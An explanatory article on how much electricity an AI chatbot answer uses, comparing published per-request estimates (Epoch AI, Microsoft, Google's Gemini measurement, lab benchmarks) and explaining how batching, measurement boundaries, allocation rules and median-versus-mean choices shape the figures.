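# How much energy an AI answer uses, and what per-request figures leave out

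## What happens when a model answers, and how its energy is counted

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that generate text on specialized chips in data centers. Since 2025, companies and researchers have published several estimates of the electricity each answer uses. Most of the recent estimates for an ordinary text answer are near 0.3 watt-hours (Wh). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh in a June 2025 blog post. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from a Google team, reported 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), from a Microsoft team, estimated a median of 0.31 Wh for large models.

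*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview from the research group Epoch AI, put the world's AI computing at tens of gigawatts in mid-2026. This large total and the small per-request figures can both be right, because they cover different equipment and work, and they are in different units.

### Watts and watt-hours

Watts measure power, the rate at which a machine uses electricity. Watt-hours (Wh) measure energy, the total it uses over time. A 1,000-watt microwave oven running for one second uses 1,000 watt-seconds. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so that is 1,000 ÷ 3,600, or about 0.28 Wh. A typical chatbot answer uses about the same amount, roughly 0.3 Wh. Engineers often use the joule instead, which is one watt for one second, so 0.3 Wh is 1,080 joules.

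Gigawatts are a rate too, so they have to be multiplied by a length of time before they can be compared with a per-answer figure. Ten gigawatts (ten billion watts) around the clock is 240 billion watt-hours a day. At 0.3 Wh each, that would cover about a hundred answers a day for every person alive, far more than people ask for.

### From prompt to answer

A user prompt is a message that a person sends to a chatbot. Each prompt triggers at least one request, and sometimes hundreds. A request is one pass through a model, from one input to one output.

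In Google's system, as Elsworth and colleagues describe it, the prompt reaches the edge of the company's network, and the data center's internal network carries it to an "AI computer". This machine has a host, made up of ordinary processors and memory, that feeds one or more trays of accelerators, the chips that run the model. Accelerators are either graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them from Nvidia, or chips such as Google's own tensor processing units (TPUs). Even for a simple question, smaller models may also score or classify the prompt so that the system can send it to a suitable larger model.

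Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments such as "un", "break" and "able". A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word answer is roughly 400 tokens. Besides what the user typed, the input usually includes the operator's standing instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation.

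The model then handles the request in two stages. In prefill, it reads all the input tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results in a working memory, the key-value cache. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the accelerators must read the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and the growing cache from memory. Prefill is mostly calculation. Decode spends much of its time moving data, at least when the chip has few requests to work on, as *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains.

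Most of the energy of an ordinary chat goes into decode because it has so many steps. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found in GPU tests that energy rose linearly with the length of the answer, and that the part independent of length was only about 6.5 joules. It concluded that prefill is negligible.

That conclusion holds for short inputs and long outputs, and it can fail badly the other way round. At Carnegie Mellon University, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, used the same kind of straight line:

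energy = fixed energy + (number of output tokens × energy per decode step)

The fixed part covers prefill and some setup. In one experiment, a small model handled 16 requests at once, each with an input of about 4,000 tokens. The whole group used 1.19 kilojoules when every answer was 10 tokens long and 5.93 kilojoules when every answer was 512 tokens long. Those totals imply that each decode step used about 9.4 joules for the group and the fixed part used about 1.1 kilojoules. The fixed part therefore accounted for over 90% of the energy of the 10-token answers and under 20% of the energy of the 512-token answers. When someone pastes in a long report and asks for a yes or no, most of the energy goes to reading the report.

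The same experiment shows that figures per token can mislead. Increasing the output from 10 to 512 tokens cut the energy per output token about tenfold, from 7.46 joules to 0.72, but raised the total energy fivefold.

### Sharing the chip

Operators usually batch requests, so an accelerator generates the next token for many of them in the same step. With continuous batching, a new request takes the place of a finished one immediately, without waiting for the rest of the batch to finish.

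Batching saves energy because a busy chip draws only somewhat more power than a half-busy one but produces many more tokens. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 generative models in 1,858 configurations and found that larger batches could cut the energy per token to between a third and a fifth of its level with smaller batches. However, each token takes longer to appear when the chip has more answers to write.

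Memory also limits batch size. Each request needs its own key-value cache, so long inputs and long answers leave room for fewer requests. Batching also does little to reduce the work of reading long inputs. In the Carnegie Mellon tests, with 10-token answers and 512-token inputs, a single request used 6.31 times as much energy per token as a batch of 16. With inputs of about 4,000 tokens, it used only 1.17 times as much.

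Batching explains much of the disagreement among older estimates. Elsworth and colleagues cite two measurements of the same open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, that differ sixfold, at about 1.7 Wh and 0.28 Wh per prompt. The higher value came from a benchmark that runs one request at a time, which makes models easy to compare but doesn't reflect how a service with millions of users runs. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that figures based on such conditions overstate the energy use of real services by 4 to 20 times.

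### What draws the power

The accelerators use the most electricity along this path, but other equipment uses it too. The host's processors and memory run the whole time. Network switches carry data between machines, and storage drives hold the model's files, saved conversations and any documents the model looks up. All of this equipment turns electricity into heat, which fans, pumps and chillers use more electricity to remove. Transformers and power supplies also lose some electricity as they reduce the grid's high voltage to the level the chips need.

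The accelerator chips' share of the total energy depends on how much of the equipment is counted. Within a single server, GPUs typically use over 60% of the energy and fans a few percent, according to *TokenPowerBench* (2025), a tool that meters each component separately. For whole data centers, Chung and colleagues cite a range of 50 to 70%, while Ostrovsky puts the chips' share at less than half. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to estimate a whole facility's power, which implies a share of 40%. It based that multiplier on a data center with one recent type of Nvidia server, and on rated maximum power rather than measured use, so some disagreement is expected.

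The usual measure of facility overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data center's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the servers, the facility uses another 0.2 for cooling, power conversion and other overhead. Oviedo and colleagues assume values mostly between 1.05 and 1.40, in line with reports from the large cloud companies. PUE doesn't show how much energy the host or the network switches use, because both count as computing equipment, so multiplying a GPU-only reading by PUE leaves them out. Epoch AI's 2.5 is a different kind of multiplier, which starts from the chip and includes the host and switches.

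A figure's measurement boundary is the set of energy uses it includes. The tests in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* measure only the GPU's energy. Google's 0.24 Wh also includes the host, idle machines and the building's overhead. Altman gave no boundary for his 0.34 Wh, so outsiders can't tell whether it matches Google's or is much narrower.

### A total divided by a count

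Even a wider boundary and better instruments would not produce a reading for one request, because a GPU's power sensors measure what the whole chip draws, and the chip may be writing dozens or hundreds of answers at once. Getting a figure for one answer requires choosing a rule for dividing the shared energy. This division is called allocation, and the choice of rule can change the figure a lot.

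Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JouleShare*, tested the obvious rule of splitting the energy in proportion to each request's tokens. They took groups of eight requests and ran every possible combination of them, 255 runs per group, recording the GPU's power each time. From these runs they calculated each request's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that here means the extra energy a request adds to the group, averaged over every order in which the eight could have joined. Judged by the Shapley values, the token rule assigned about a quarter of the energy to the wrong requests.

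The misplaced share varied widely, from 5 to 8% for ordinary chat with short prompts to as much as 46% in groups that mixed short prompts with very long ones. It was higher in the mixed groups because the rule assigns the same energy to every token, although reading a token takes much less energy than writing one. These percentages may not apply to commercial services, because the largest model in the test had 14 billion parameters, while Oviedo and colleagues assume 200 billion or more for leading chatbots.

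The Shapley value is a well-argued choice, but there are others. One is to assign each request only the extra energy it causes, but *GreenPassport* (2026), a proposal for carbon accounting of AI requests, warns that this gives unstable results when a machine is lightly loaded.

In practice, then, every published figure is an average of some kind:

energy per request = energy inside the boundary over some period ÷ number of requests in that period

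Methods of calculating energy use vary. Vellaisamy and colleagues divide the energy of one batch by the number of requests in it. Chung and colleagues wait until the server reaches a steady state, then divide its energy by the number of tokens it generates. Google adds up the energy of all the machines that serve Gemini over a day or longer and divides by the number of user prompts.

An energy figure also depends on the unit it is divided by. Oviedo and colleagues define a query as one input and the one output the model produces from it, which is a single request. Google counts prompts, but Mytton notes in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google's paper never precisely defines the word. If one user prompt sets off five requests, the energy per prompt is five times the energy per request, even though the total electricity used is the same.

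### Median and mean

Google and Microsoft both give the median energy per request, which is the middle value when requests are ranked by energy use. The mean is the total energy divided by the number of requests. The two are close when requests use similar amounts of energy, but AI requests vary. Suppose nine requests use 0.3 Wh each and a tenth, a long piece of analysis, uses 10 Wh. The median is 0.3 Wh and the mean is 1.27 Wh. Multiplying the median by ten gives 3 Wh, but the ten requests used 12.7 Wh.

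Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts that use a great deal of energy can pull the mean far above the energy a typical prompt uses. The median is a sensible way to describe a typical prompt, but multiplying it by a number of prompts to get a total is a mistake. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, give an example from the *Washington Post*, where two writers used the one-second microwave comparison to conclude that 100 questions use about as much electricity as heating a burrito. That comparison was based on a median, but the electricity for 100 questions depends on the mean and on how many requests each question sets off.

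In Garland and Heneghan's model of AI use at Australian universities, the 10% of requests that used the most energy accounted for about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical per-request figure by the number of visible prompts underestimated the total by a factor of about 3.4 at present levels of use, partly because of those heavy requests and partly because some prompts set off several requests. The shares depend on the mix of tasks, which Garland and Heneghan assumed for illustration, but any mix with a few very long requests will push the mean above the median.

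### Who wants the number

Users mostly want to know whether their own habits matter, and an unexplained average does not help them much. In Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?*, Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face said that a rigorous answer to the title's question would have to be a range. Someone deciding whether to send one more prompt would also want to know its marginal energy, the extra electricity it causes, but the published figures are averages.

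Companies that report their greenhouse gas emissions need a total for a year of AI use. Under the most common accounting standard, services a company buys fall into Scope 3 Category 1, and in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, Llopis-Garcia (2026) argues that AI belongs there. The largest companies in the European Union must disclose every significant Scope 3 category if climate change is material to their business. Companies' AI bills often list tokens, but no major provider publishes its energy per token. Many companies leave AI out, or multiply what they spend on it by a general emissions factor for computer services. Llopis-Garcia estimates that the spending-based method gives 1.7 to 12.3 times the physical emissions, though nobody has checked his own method against metered energy either.

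Grid planners have to know how much new demand will appear, where and when. Until recently, forecasters commonly multiplied a per-query energy figure by expected growth in users. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, calls the results weak extrapolations. The forecasts he trusts start from equipment shipments or lists of built and announced data centers, with assumptions about how hard the machines will run.

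## Estimating one answer's energy from tokens and hardware

Nobody outside the AI companies can meter their servers, so most published figures for ChatGPT and its competitors are calculations. In one form or another, each calculation divides the power a server draws by the number of tokens it writes per second to get the energy per token. Power is easier to estimate than speed, because manufacturers publish ratings and researchers have metered similar machines, and estimates differ mostly because they assume different speeds.

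### Epoch AI's 0.3 watt-hours

In February 2025 Epoch AI published an estimate of the energy used per answer by GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model. The calculation starts by counting the floating-point operations in an answer, each a single addition or multiplication. Writing one token takes about two operations for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, so they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

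OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. Epoch AI's best guess was 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two, and it took the high end, 400 billion, so as not to understate the energy. It then assumed that a quarter of them were active. For the length of the answer it chose 500 tokens, or about 400 words, which is nearly twice the average in a large set of chatbot conversations. The rest of the calculation is short:

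- 500 tokens × 2 operations × 100 billion active parameters = 100 trillion operations
- 100 trillion operations ÷ 989 trillion per second = 0.1 seconds, on an Nvidia H100 chip at its theoretical maximum speed
- 0.1 seconds ÷ 10% compute utilization = 1 second
- 1 second × 1,500 watts × 70% = 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 Wh

The one second is the answer's share of the chip's time, not the time the user waits.

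An H100 has a power rating of 700 watts. Epoch AI raised this to 1,500 watts to cover the chip's share of the server, the cooling and the building's other overhead. Its 70% figure for power draw comes from Microsoft researchers, who sent a steady stream of requests to several models and found that the GPUs typically drew 60 to 80% of their rated power.

The 10% utilization figure is rougher, and Epoch AI supported it with prices. At the time, companies hosting the open model Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, charged about $3.50 per million output tokens, enough to rent an H100 for about an hour and three quarters. An H100 at its peak speed for 8-bit numbers, the format these companies normally use, could do the arithmetic for a million tokens in under seven minutes. The chips therefore ran at about 6% of peak if the hosts made no profit, and at a higher percentage if they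 did, because less of the price went on hardware. The price also has to cover quiet hours, so some of the gap may be idle time. Epoch AI acknowledged that idle chips would draw less than 70% of full power, which would lower the energy estimate.

### Which assumption matters most

The calculation only multiplies and divides, so halving the utilization has the same effect on the estimate as doubling the answer's length or the model's size. Some assumptions could be further off than others. The table changes one assumption at a time.

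| Assumption | Epoch AI's value | Alternative | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 500 tokens | 261 tokens, the average in the set of chatbot conversations | 0.15 Wh |
| | | 1,400 tokens, about what OpenAI's reasoning model o1 wrote in Epoch AI's small test | 0.8 Wh |
| Model size | 100 billion active parameters | 37 billion, as in the open model DeepSeek-V3 | 0.11 Wh |
| | | 200 billion, if GPT-4o uses all its parameters for every token | 0.6 Wh |
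| Compute utilization | 10% | 30%, the low end for training | 0.10 Wh |
| | | 1%, about what one benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 implies | 3 Wh |

Utilization has the widest range and is the number outsiders know least about. The 1% comes from benchmarks that Oviedo and colleagues collected for their own estimate. In one, a server with eight H100s generated 3,662 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 405B. At two operations per parameter for each token, each chip performed about 370 trillion useful operations per second, or 38% of the peak that Epoch AI used. In another, ten H100s generated 1,300 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, so each chip performed under 10 trillion useful operations per second, about 1% of the same peak.

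The same utilization figure therefore can't be used for all models. Epoch AI thought DeepSeek's models, which have so few active parameters, had a good chance of using less energy per token than GPT-4o. Oviedo and colleagues estimated that an ordinary query uses 0.63 Wh on DeepSeek-R1 and 0.39 Wh on Llama 3.1 405B, which has eleven times as many active parameters.

Memory explains part of this, because a server has to hold all of a model's parameters, active or not. Chung and colleagues compared Qwen 3 models on Nvidia's B200, the generation after the H100. A model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, used 3.56 times less energy per token than a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters. But a model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, used more energy per token than the 32-billion model because holding all its parameters took more GPUs. It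 still used far less than a 235-billion-parameter model would have if all its parameters were active.

Answer length is easier to check, at least for models without hidden reasoning, since anyone can count the words in a reply. For a given model and chips, it is also the main reason one short question uses more energy than another. Epoch AI's method assigns the same energy to every output token, which is roughly accurate for ordinary chat. *From Prompts to Power* (Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas, 2025) found that energy rose almost linearly with length for inputs and answers of up to about 900 tokens.

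Energy use grows faster than text length because the key-value cache that the model reads for each new token keeps growing. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, account for this in a formula with separate terms for reading the input, reading the cache and computing the next token. They derived the terms from the model's design, so the formula doesn't need refitting for each new model. Across 13 models on H100s, its average error was about 12%, roughly a third of the error of the best earlier formulas. The formula doesn't cover everything that matters for a chatbot, because it has no term for batch size and was tested only on models that use all their parameters for every token.

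### Measured speed in place of theoretical speed

Oviedo and colleagues avoided guessing a utilization figure by starting from measured speeds. Their equation is:

energy per query (Wh) = (PUE ÷ 3.6) × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ tokens per second

Multiplying kilowatts by seconds gives kilojoules, and dividing by 3.6 converts those to watt-hours. Tokens per second counts the whole server's output across all the answers it is writing, so the equation already divides the power among simultaneous requests. The equation leaves out the model's parameter count and the hardware's theoretical peak performance because the measured speed already reflects them.

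Suppose a server with eight H100s draws 70% of its 10.2-kilowatt maximum, or 7.14 kilowatts, in a data center with a PUE of 1.2. In one benchmark that Oviedo and colleagues collected, such a server generated 2,050 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 405B, for inputs of 500 tokens and answers of 2,000. At that speed, a 300-token answer uses 0.35 Wh. A second benchmark with the same model, number of chips and text lengths reached 3,662 tokens per second, which lowers the estimate to 0.20 Wh. Even measured speeds can differ by a factor of almost two, depending on who ran the test and with what software.

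Because no single set of inputs is right, Oviedo and colleagues used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. For each of 10,000 simulated queries, they drew an output length, a server power and a PUE. The median output length was 300 tokens, and half were between 129 and 618. The input was always 500 tokens. Server power was mostly between 40 and 90% of the maximum. They calculated the speed for each output length with a formula they had fitted to the benchmarks.

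For three open models above 200 billion parameters, the median estimate was 0.31 Wh per answer, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. Most of that range probably reflects the mix of short and long answers, because its top is nearly four times its bottom and the middle half of the output lengths has a similar spread. The range doesn't measure how wrong the median could be for a real service.

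The choice of model matters as much. The same method gave 0.06 Wh for Mixtral 8x22B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model, and 0.09 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.63 Wh for DeepSeek-R1. Companies don't say how large their chatbots' models are, so the 0.31 Wh applies to ChatGPT or Claude only if their models resemble the three large open ones.

Some of the inputs to the estimate mattered little. When Oviedo and colleagues let power rise with speed instead of sampling it separately, the median rose by 3%. When they counted the 500 input tokens along with the output, the median changed by less than 6.5%, though long inputs have a much larger effect. The weakest input is the speed of DeepSeek-R1. They had only three benchmark results for it, and their speed formula has three coefficients, which leaves almost nothing to test the formula with. The benchmarks also come from fully loaded servers.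 To total the energy of a whole fleet, Oviedo and colleagues multiply by 1.31 for uneven demand, networking and spare machines, but the 0.31 Wh figure excludes that factor.

Oviedo and colleagues note in *Joule* that their median is close to Altman's 0.34 Wh, Google's metered 0.24 Wh and Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh. The match with Epoch AI supports their estimate less than it seems to, because both calculations assume a power draw of about 70% of the same Nvidia server's rating, based partly on the same Microsoft measurements. They are independent mainly in how they estimate speed. Google's figure is better evidence because it comes from machines in service, although the models and text lengths behind it are unknown.

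### Why older estimates were ten times higher

Before 2025, the usual figure was 3 Wh per ChatGPT query, often described as ten times the energy of a Google search. Google had published the search figure, 0.3 Wh, in 2009. The 3 Wh figure came from a 2023 article in *Joule* by Alex de Vries, who used an estimate of ChatGPT's computing needs by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Epoch AI traced the difference to a few inputs. The SemiAnalysis estimate assumed 4,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens (about 1,500 words) per query. It also assumed a model with 175 billion parameters, all of them active, running on Nvidia's older A100 chips. De Vries assumed that the servers drew their full rated power of 800 watts per chip. In Epoch AI's calculation, the longer answer and the larger model alone would raise the energy from 0.3 to about 2 Wh. Less efficient chips, the long input and full power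 can account for the rest.

Some of these assumptions were reasonable in early 2023, when ChatGPT ran on older hardware and larger models were common, but the assumed answer length was not typical even then. The figure stayed in use after none of the assumptions held. Caravaca and colleagues found that a browser extension, GPTFootprint, still assigned 2.9 Wh to every query, regardless of the model or the length of the answer.

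A measurement from the same period seemed to confirm the high figure. In 2022, Sasha Luccioni and colleagues metered BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, while it answered real requests, and found that it used about 4 Wh per query. The measurement was sound, but it came from a research project, not a commercial service. The machines received 558 requests an hour and handled them without batching.

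The GPUs drew only about a quarter of their rated power on average, so ten times as many requests could at most have quadrupled their draw. If the machines could have handled that traffic in batches, the energy per request would have fallen by at least 60%. The same reasoning applies to any lightly used service, including a company's private chatbot that gets a few hundred questions a day.

### What laboratories measure

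Researchers can run open models on their own or rented machines and measure the power they use. These results, too, depend heavily on how many requests the machine handles at once.

AI Energy Score, a public ranking from Hugging Face and the software company Salesforce, sends one request at a time. ML.ENERGY, which Chung and colleagues run at the University of Michigan, sends the server many requests at once, as a commercial service would. The sixfold gap that the Google team cited for Llama 3.1 70B is between these two benchmarks. It has since grown to about fortyfold. Oviedo and colleagues cite a median of 0.04 Wh per answer for the same model from version 3.0 of ML.ENERGY, compared with 1.72 Wh from AI Energy Score.

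Oviedo and colleagues reduce the gap from about forty-fold to about 25-fold by adjusting AI Energy Score's figure for number format. They divide its 1.72 Wh by 1.7 because a busy H100 writes about 1.7 times as many tokens per second when parameters are stored as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. But Chung and colleagues found that at batch sizes of 8 to 16, the 8-bit versions used more energy than the 16-bit ones in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%. Dividing by 1.7 therefore probably makes the figure too low for a batch of one. Both benchmarks ran the model in 16-bit format, so the forty-fold gap is the fairer comparison, though a small part of it may come from comparing a mean with a median.

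In the ML.ENERGY measurements that Chung and colleagues published in 2026, the average chat answer was 717 tokens long and used 184 joules, or 0.05 Wh, of GPU energy. If GPUs use 50 to 70% of a data center's electricity, as Chung and colleagues cite, the figure for the whole building would be about 0.07 to 0.10 Wh. This estimate is lower than those for GPT-4o because the average includes smaller models and is based on newer B200 chips and the most efficient settings for each model. In matched tests at the same response speed, a B200 usually used less energy than an H100, with a median saving of 35%.

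A commercial service can't always use the most efficient settings, because it also has to answer quickly and because memory limits how many requests it can process together. When Chung and colleagues ran GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on a single H100, they could fit a batch of only 64 requests. On two H100s they could fit 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68%. Adding a second chip saved energy because the first had been short of memory, not computing power.

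Caravaca and colleagues, at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, ran a broader study with less realistic traffic. They made over 32,500 measurements with nearly a million prompts, on 21 combinations of GPUs. They tested 55 existing models and 100 variants that they built by changing one feature at a time, such as the number of layers.

The clearest result is again about batching. With inputs and answers of 300 tokens each, Llama 3.1 405B used 21.7 Wh to answer a single prompt in 15.4 seconds. A batch of 100 such prompts used 60.4 Wh, or 0.6 Wh each, and took 29.4 seconds. Energy per prompt fell 36-fold, while the wait nearly doubled. The model, chips and text were the same in both runs, so this is the best evidence that utilization is the assumption to worry about in Epoch AI's calculation.

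Caravaca and colleagues also measured the effect of text length. A 900-token prompt with a 100-token answer used 2.19 times as much energy as a 100-token prompt with an answer of the same length, and a 100-token prompt with a 900-token answer used 11 times as much. The number of parameters predicted energy use poorly. Alone, it accounted for about half of the variation between models, and some models of equal size differed nearly tenfold. Energy rose in proportion to the number of layers but roughly with the square of the model's width, which is the number of values that represent each token inside the model.

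The study used rented virtual machines on which the team could meter only the GPUs, so its figures leave out the energy used by the rest of the server and the building. In the main tests, all the prompts in a batch had the same length, which never happens in real traffic. In another 125 experiments with mixed lengths, though, a statistical model trained on the team's measurements predicted the energy with an average error of about 14%.

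### Models nobody outside can measure

That statistical model also runs in a browser extension, which Caravaca and colleagues released to estimate the energy of conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. In their tests it predicted the energy of an open model it had not been fitted to within about 10%, but they knew the open model's size, its design and the chips it ran on. For ChatGPT, they have to infer the size from benchmark scores and similar open models, so any error in the inferred size carries over into the energy estimate.

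Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, tried to get around this with something anyone can observe, the speed at which a service replies. They took public speed tests of 30 models, run through the interfaces that companies offer to software developers, and calculated:

energy per query = (delay before the first token + output tokens ÷ tokens per second) × the query's share of the server's power × PUE

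Jegham and colleagues used an equation much like that of Oviedo and colleagues, but its tokens per second are those of a single user's answer, so the query's share of the server's power has to be assumed separately. They assigned each model to a size class and each class to a number of GPUs, treating GPT-4o and other flagship models whose details are undisclosed as large models that need all eight GPUs in a server. They assumed that every server handles eight requests at a time, because the first words usually appear within a second and earlier studies had linked such short delays to batches of 4 to 16. For a GPT-4o query with 100 input tokens and 300 output tokens, they estimated 0.42 Wh.

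That figure depends on the batch size. If the server handled a batch of 16 requests at the observed speed and drew the same power, the estimate would be 0.21 Wh. Chung and colleagues ran chat requests on a 32-billion-parameter model in batches of up to 512 on a single B200.

The larger problem is that the formula treats every slow reply as a high-energy one. Old chips write slowly and use more energy per answer, but new chips running very large batches also write slowly for each user, and they use less. For example, GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, replied more slowly through OpenAI than through Microsoft's cloud, and more slowly than GPT-4o itself. Jegham and colleagues concluded that OpenAI ran it on older A100s, and so estimated 0.42 Wh for it, the same as for GPT-4o. That may be right, but larger batches on newer chips would also explain the speed, and the energy would then be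 much lower.

Jegham and colleagues' results for open models suggest that the problem is serious. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters, and the team assumed the same hardware for both. Yet they estimated 1.10 Wh for Llama 3.1 and 0.25 Wh for Llama 3.3 on a short query, and 11.6 Wh and 1.6 Wh on a long one with 10,000 input tokens. The gap comes from how fast the services happened to reply in the tests. The 1.10 Wh figure is also more than 25 times ML.ENERGY's 0.04 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B. ML.ENERGY leaves out servers and cooling, but they can't explain nearly so large a difference. The GPT-4o figure may therefore be close to the other estimates partly by luck.

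The newest method, CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), starts from measurements of open models. Sustainable AI Group, a consulting firm, introduced it on September 29, 2026. Luccioni founded the firm with Boris Gamazaychikov, a former Salesforce sustainability executive, and the two had previously created AI Energy Score, according to Trellis' *Former Salesforce sustainability exec starts AI consulting practice*.

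Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates the energy use of closed models from tests of open ones. The firm measured the power use of open models on known hardware under realistic loads, in more than 2,400 test runs that processed over 425 million tokens. It then matches each closed model to the open models whose observed performance is closest, and places it on the power curves from the tests to get its energy per token.

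This method replaces Jegham and colleagues' assumed share of a server's power with a measured one. Its boundary is also wider, covering host servers, idle capacity, cooling and power distribution. The dashboard's default PUE of 1.45, the average for US data centers, pushes the figures up for large cloud companies. Jegham and colleagues used 1.12 for Microsoft's data centers, and that difference alone adds 29%, though users can change the setting.

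The CLEER dashboard gives every model the same number of tokens to read and write, so it compares energy per token. A model that writes twice as much to answer the same question will use about twice the energy, but the comparison won't reflect that. A company that has its own token counts can account for the difference by multiplying them by the per-token figures.

The matching step is the weak point. A model's observed performance depends on its size, chips and batch sizes, so a small model on old chips can perform the same as a large model on new ones while using a different amount of energy. CLEER sensibly gives a range, but the range is only as reliable as the choice of matching models. Outsiders can't check the matches without figures from the providers.

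## Google's measurement of Gemini, and where it draws the boundary

Google can meter its own servers, and in August 2025 it published the most detailed account until then of how much energy a popular chatbot's answers use. Elsworth and colleagues reported that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. They also published their formulas and a breakdown by component, so readers can see what the figure includes and calculate how a different boundary would change it.

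### From power supplies to prompts

The team first listed every language model that serves the Gemini app, including the supporting models that score, rank and classify prompts or route them to another model. Benchmarks miss the supporting models because they test one model at a time. The team then used Google's job records to find which machines had run each model. A machine here means one host tray and the accelerator trays connected to it.

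For each machine, Google read the power at the supply units that feed the trays, not just at the GPU as many laboratory studies do. Google also logged how long each machine was assigned to a model and how much of that time it was idle. The formulas use these quantities:

- P_host and P_accel: the average power of the host and of the accelerators in a given hour
- P_total: the two added together
- P_idle: the machine's power when it is idle
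- t_total: the time the machine was assigned to the model
- t_idle: the part of that time it spent idle
- PUE: the ratio for the whole data center campus

With Σ meaning a sum over every machine and every hour, the energy divides up as follows:

- Total: E_total = Σ (P_total × t_total × PUE)
- Facility overhead: E_overhead = Σ (P_total × t_total × (PUE − 1))
- Idle machines: E_idle = Σ (P_idle × t_idle)
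- Active machines: E_active = E_total − E_overhead − E_idle
- Active host: E_host = E_active × P_host ÷ P_total
- Active accelerators: E_accel = E_active × P_accel ÷ P_total

Google then divides each amount by Q, the number of user prompts in the same period. The period is at least a day, so the few prompts that straddle its start or end have a negligible effect on the result.

A hypothetical machine that draws 5 kilowatts on average for 24 hours, on a campus with a PUE of 1.1, accounts for 5 × 24 × 1.1 = 132 kilowatt-hours, of which 12 are overhead. If it idles for four of those hours at 2 kilowatts, idling uses 8 kilowatt-hours, leaving 112 for active work. If the host draws 30% of the power during active work, it uses about 34 of the 112 kilowatt-hours and the accelerators use about 78. If the machine answers 550,000 prompts that day, the total comes to 0.24 watt-hours per prompt.

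### What the 0.24 watt-hours contain

Google's real figures for May 2025 are in the table. The last column covers only the data centers with the lowest energy per prompt.

| Component | All data centers | Share of total | Most efficient 10% of data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 Wh | 58% | 0.10 Wh |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% | 0.04 Wh |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 10% | 0.02 Wh |
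| Facility overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% | 0.01 Wh |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | | 0.17 Wh |

The whole service therefore used about 1.7 times as much energy as its accelerators alone. Others had guessed at this multiplier. AI Energy Score, which meters only the GPU, suggests adding 30% for the host and then applying a PUE of 1.2, which gives 1.56. *MIT Technology Review* doubled the GPU's energy. Google's host added about 43%, more than AI Energy Score's 30%, while its buildings added about 9%, less than the 20% implied by a PUE of 1.2. These two differences almost cancel, so idle machines account for the gap between 1.56 and 1.7.

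Google counts idle machines because a service needs spare ones to absorb surges in traffic and take over when others fail, according to *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025), the company's announcement of the study. The 0.02 Wh for idle machines leaves out some of the energy used by spare capacity, because a machine running at a fraction of its load counts as active and the cooling for an idle machine counts as overhead. How much a quiet period adds to each request depends on the load, which the next section covers.

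The multiplier is also based on Google's unusually efficient data centers, which have an average PUE of 1.09. A chatbot in an ordinary data center would need more energy for cooling and power conversion.

### Two reasons for a 2.4-fold gap

Elsworth and colleagues also calculated the figure more narrowly, to resemble earlier studies, and got 0.10 Wh. Vahdat and Dean call that result "an optimistic scenario at best." The full figure is 2.4 times as large, but only part of the gap is energy that narrower studies leave out.

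The narrow method counts only the active accelerators, and it uses data only from the most efficient 10% of data centers, to imitate a benchmark that keeps its chips busy. The accelerators used 0.10 Wh in those data centers and 0.14 Wh across the fleet, 1.4 times as much. Adding the host, the idle machines and the overhead raises the fleet figure to 0.24 Wh, a further factor of 1.7, for a combined factor of 2.4. Applying the full boundary first gives the same factors. It raises the figure for the most efficient data centers from 0.10 to 0.17 Wh, and moving to the whole fleet raises that to 0.24 Wh.

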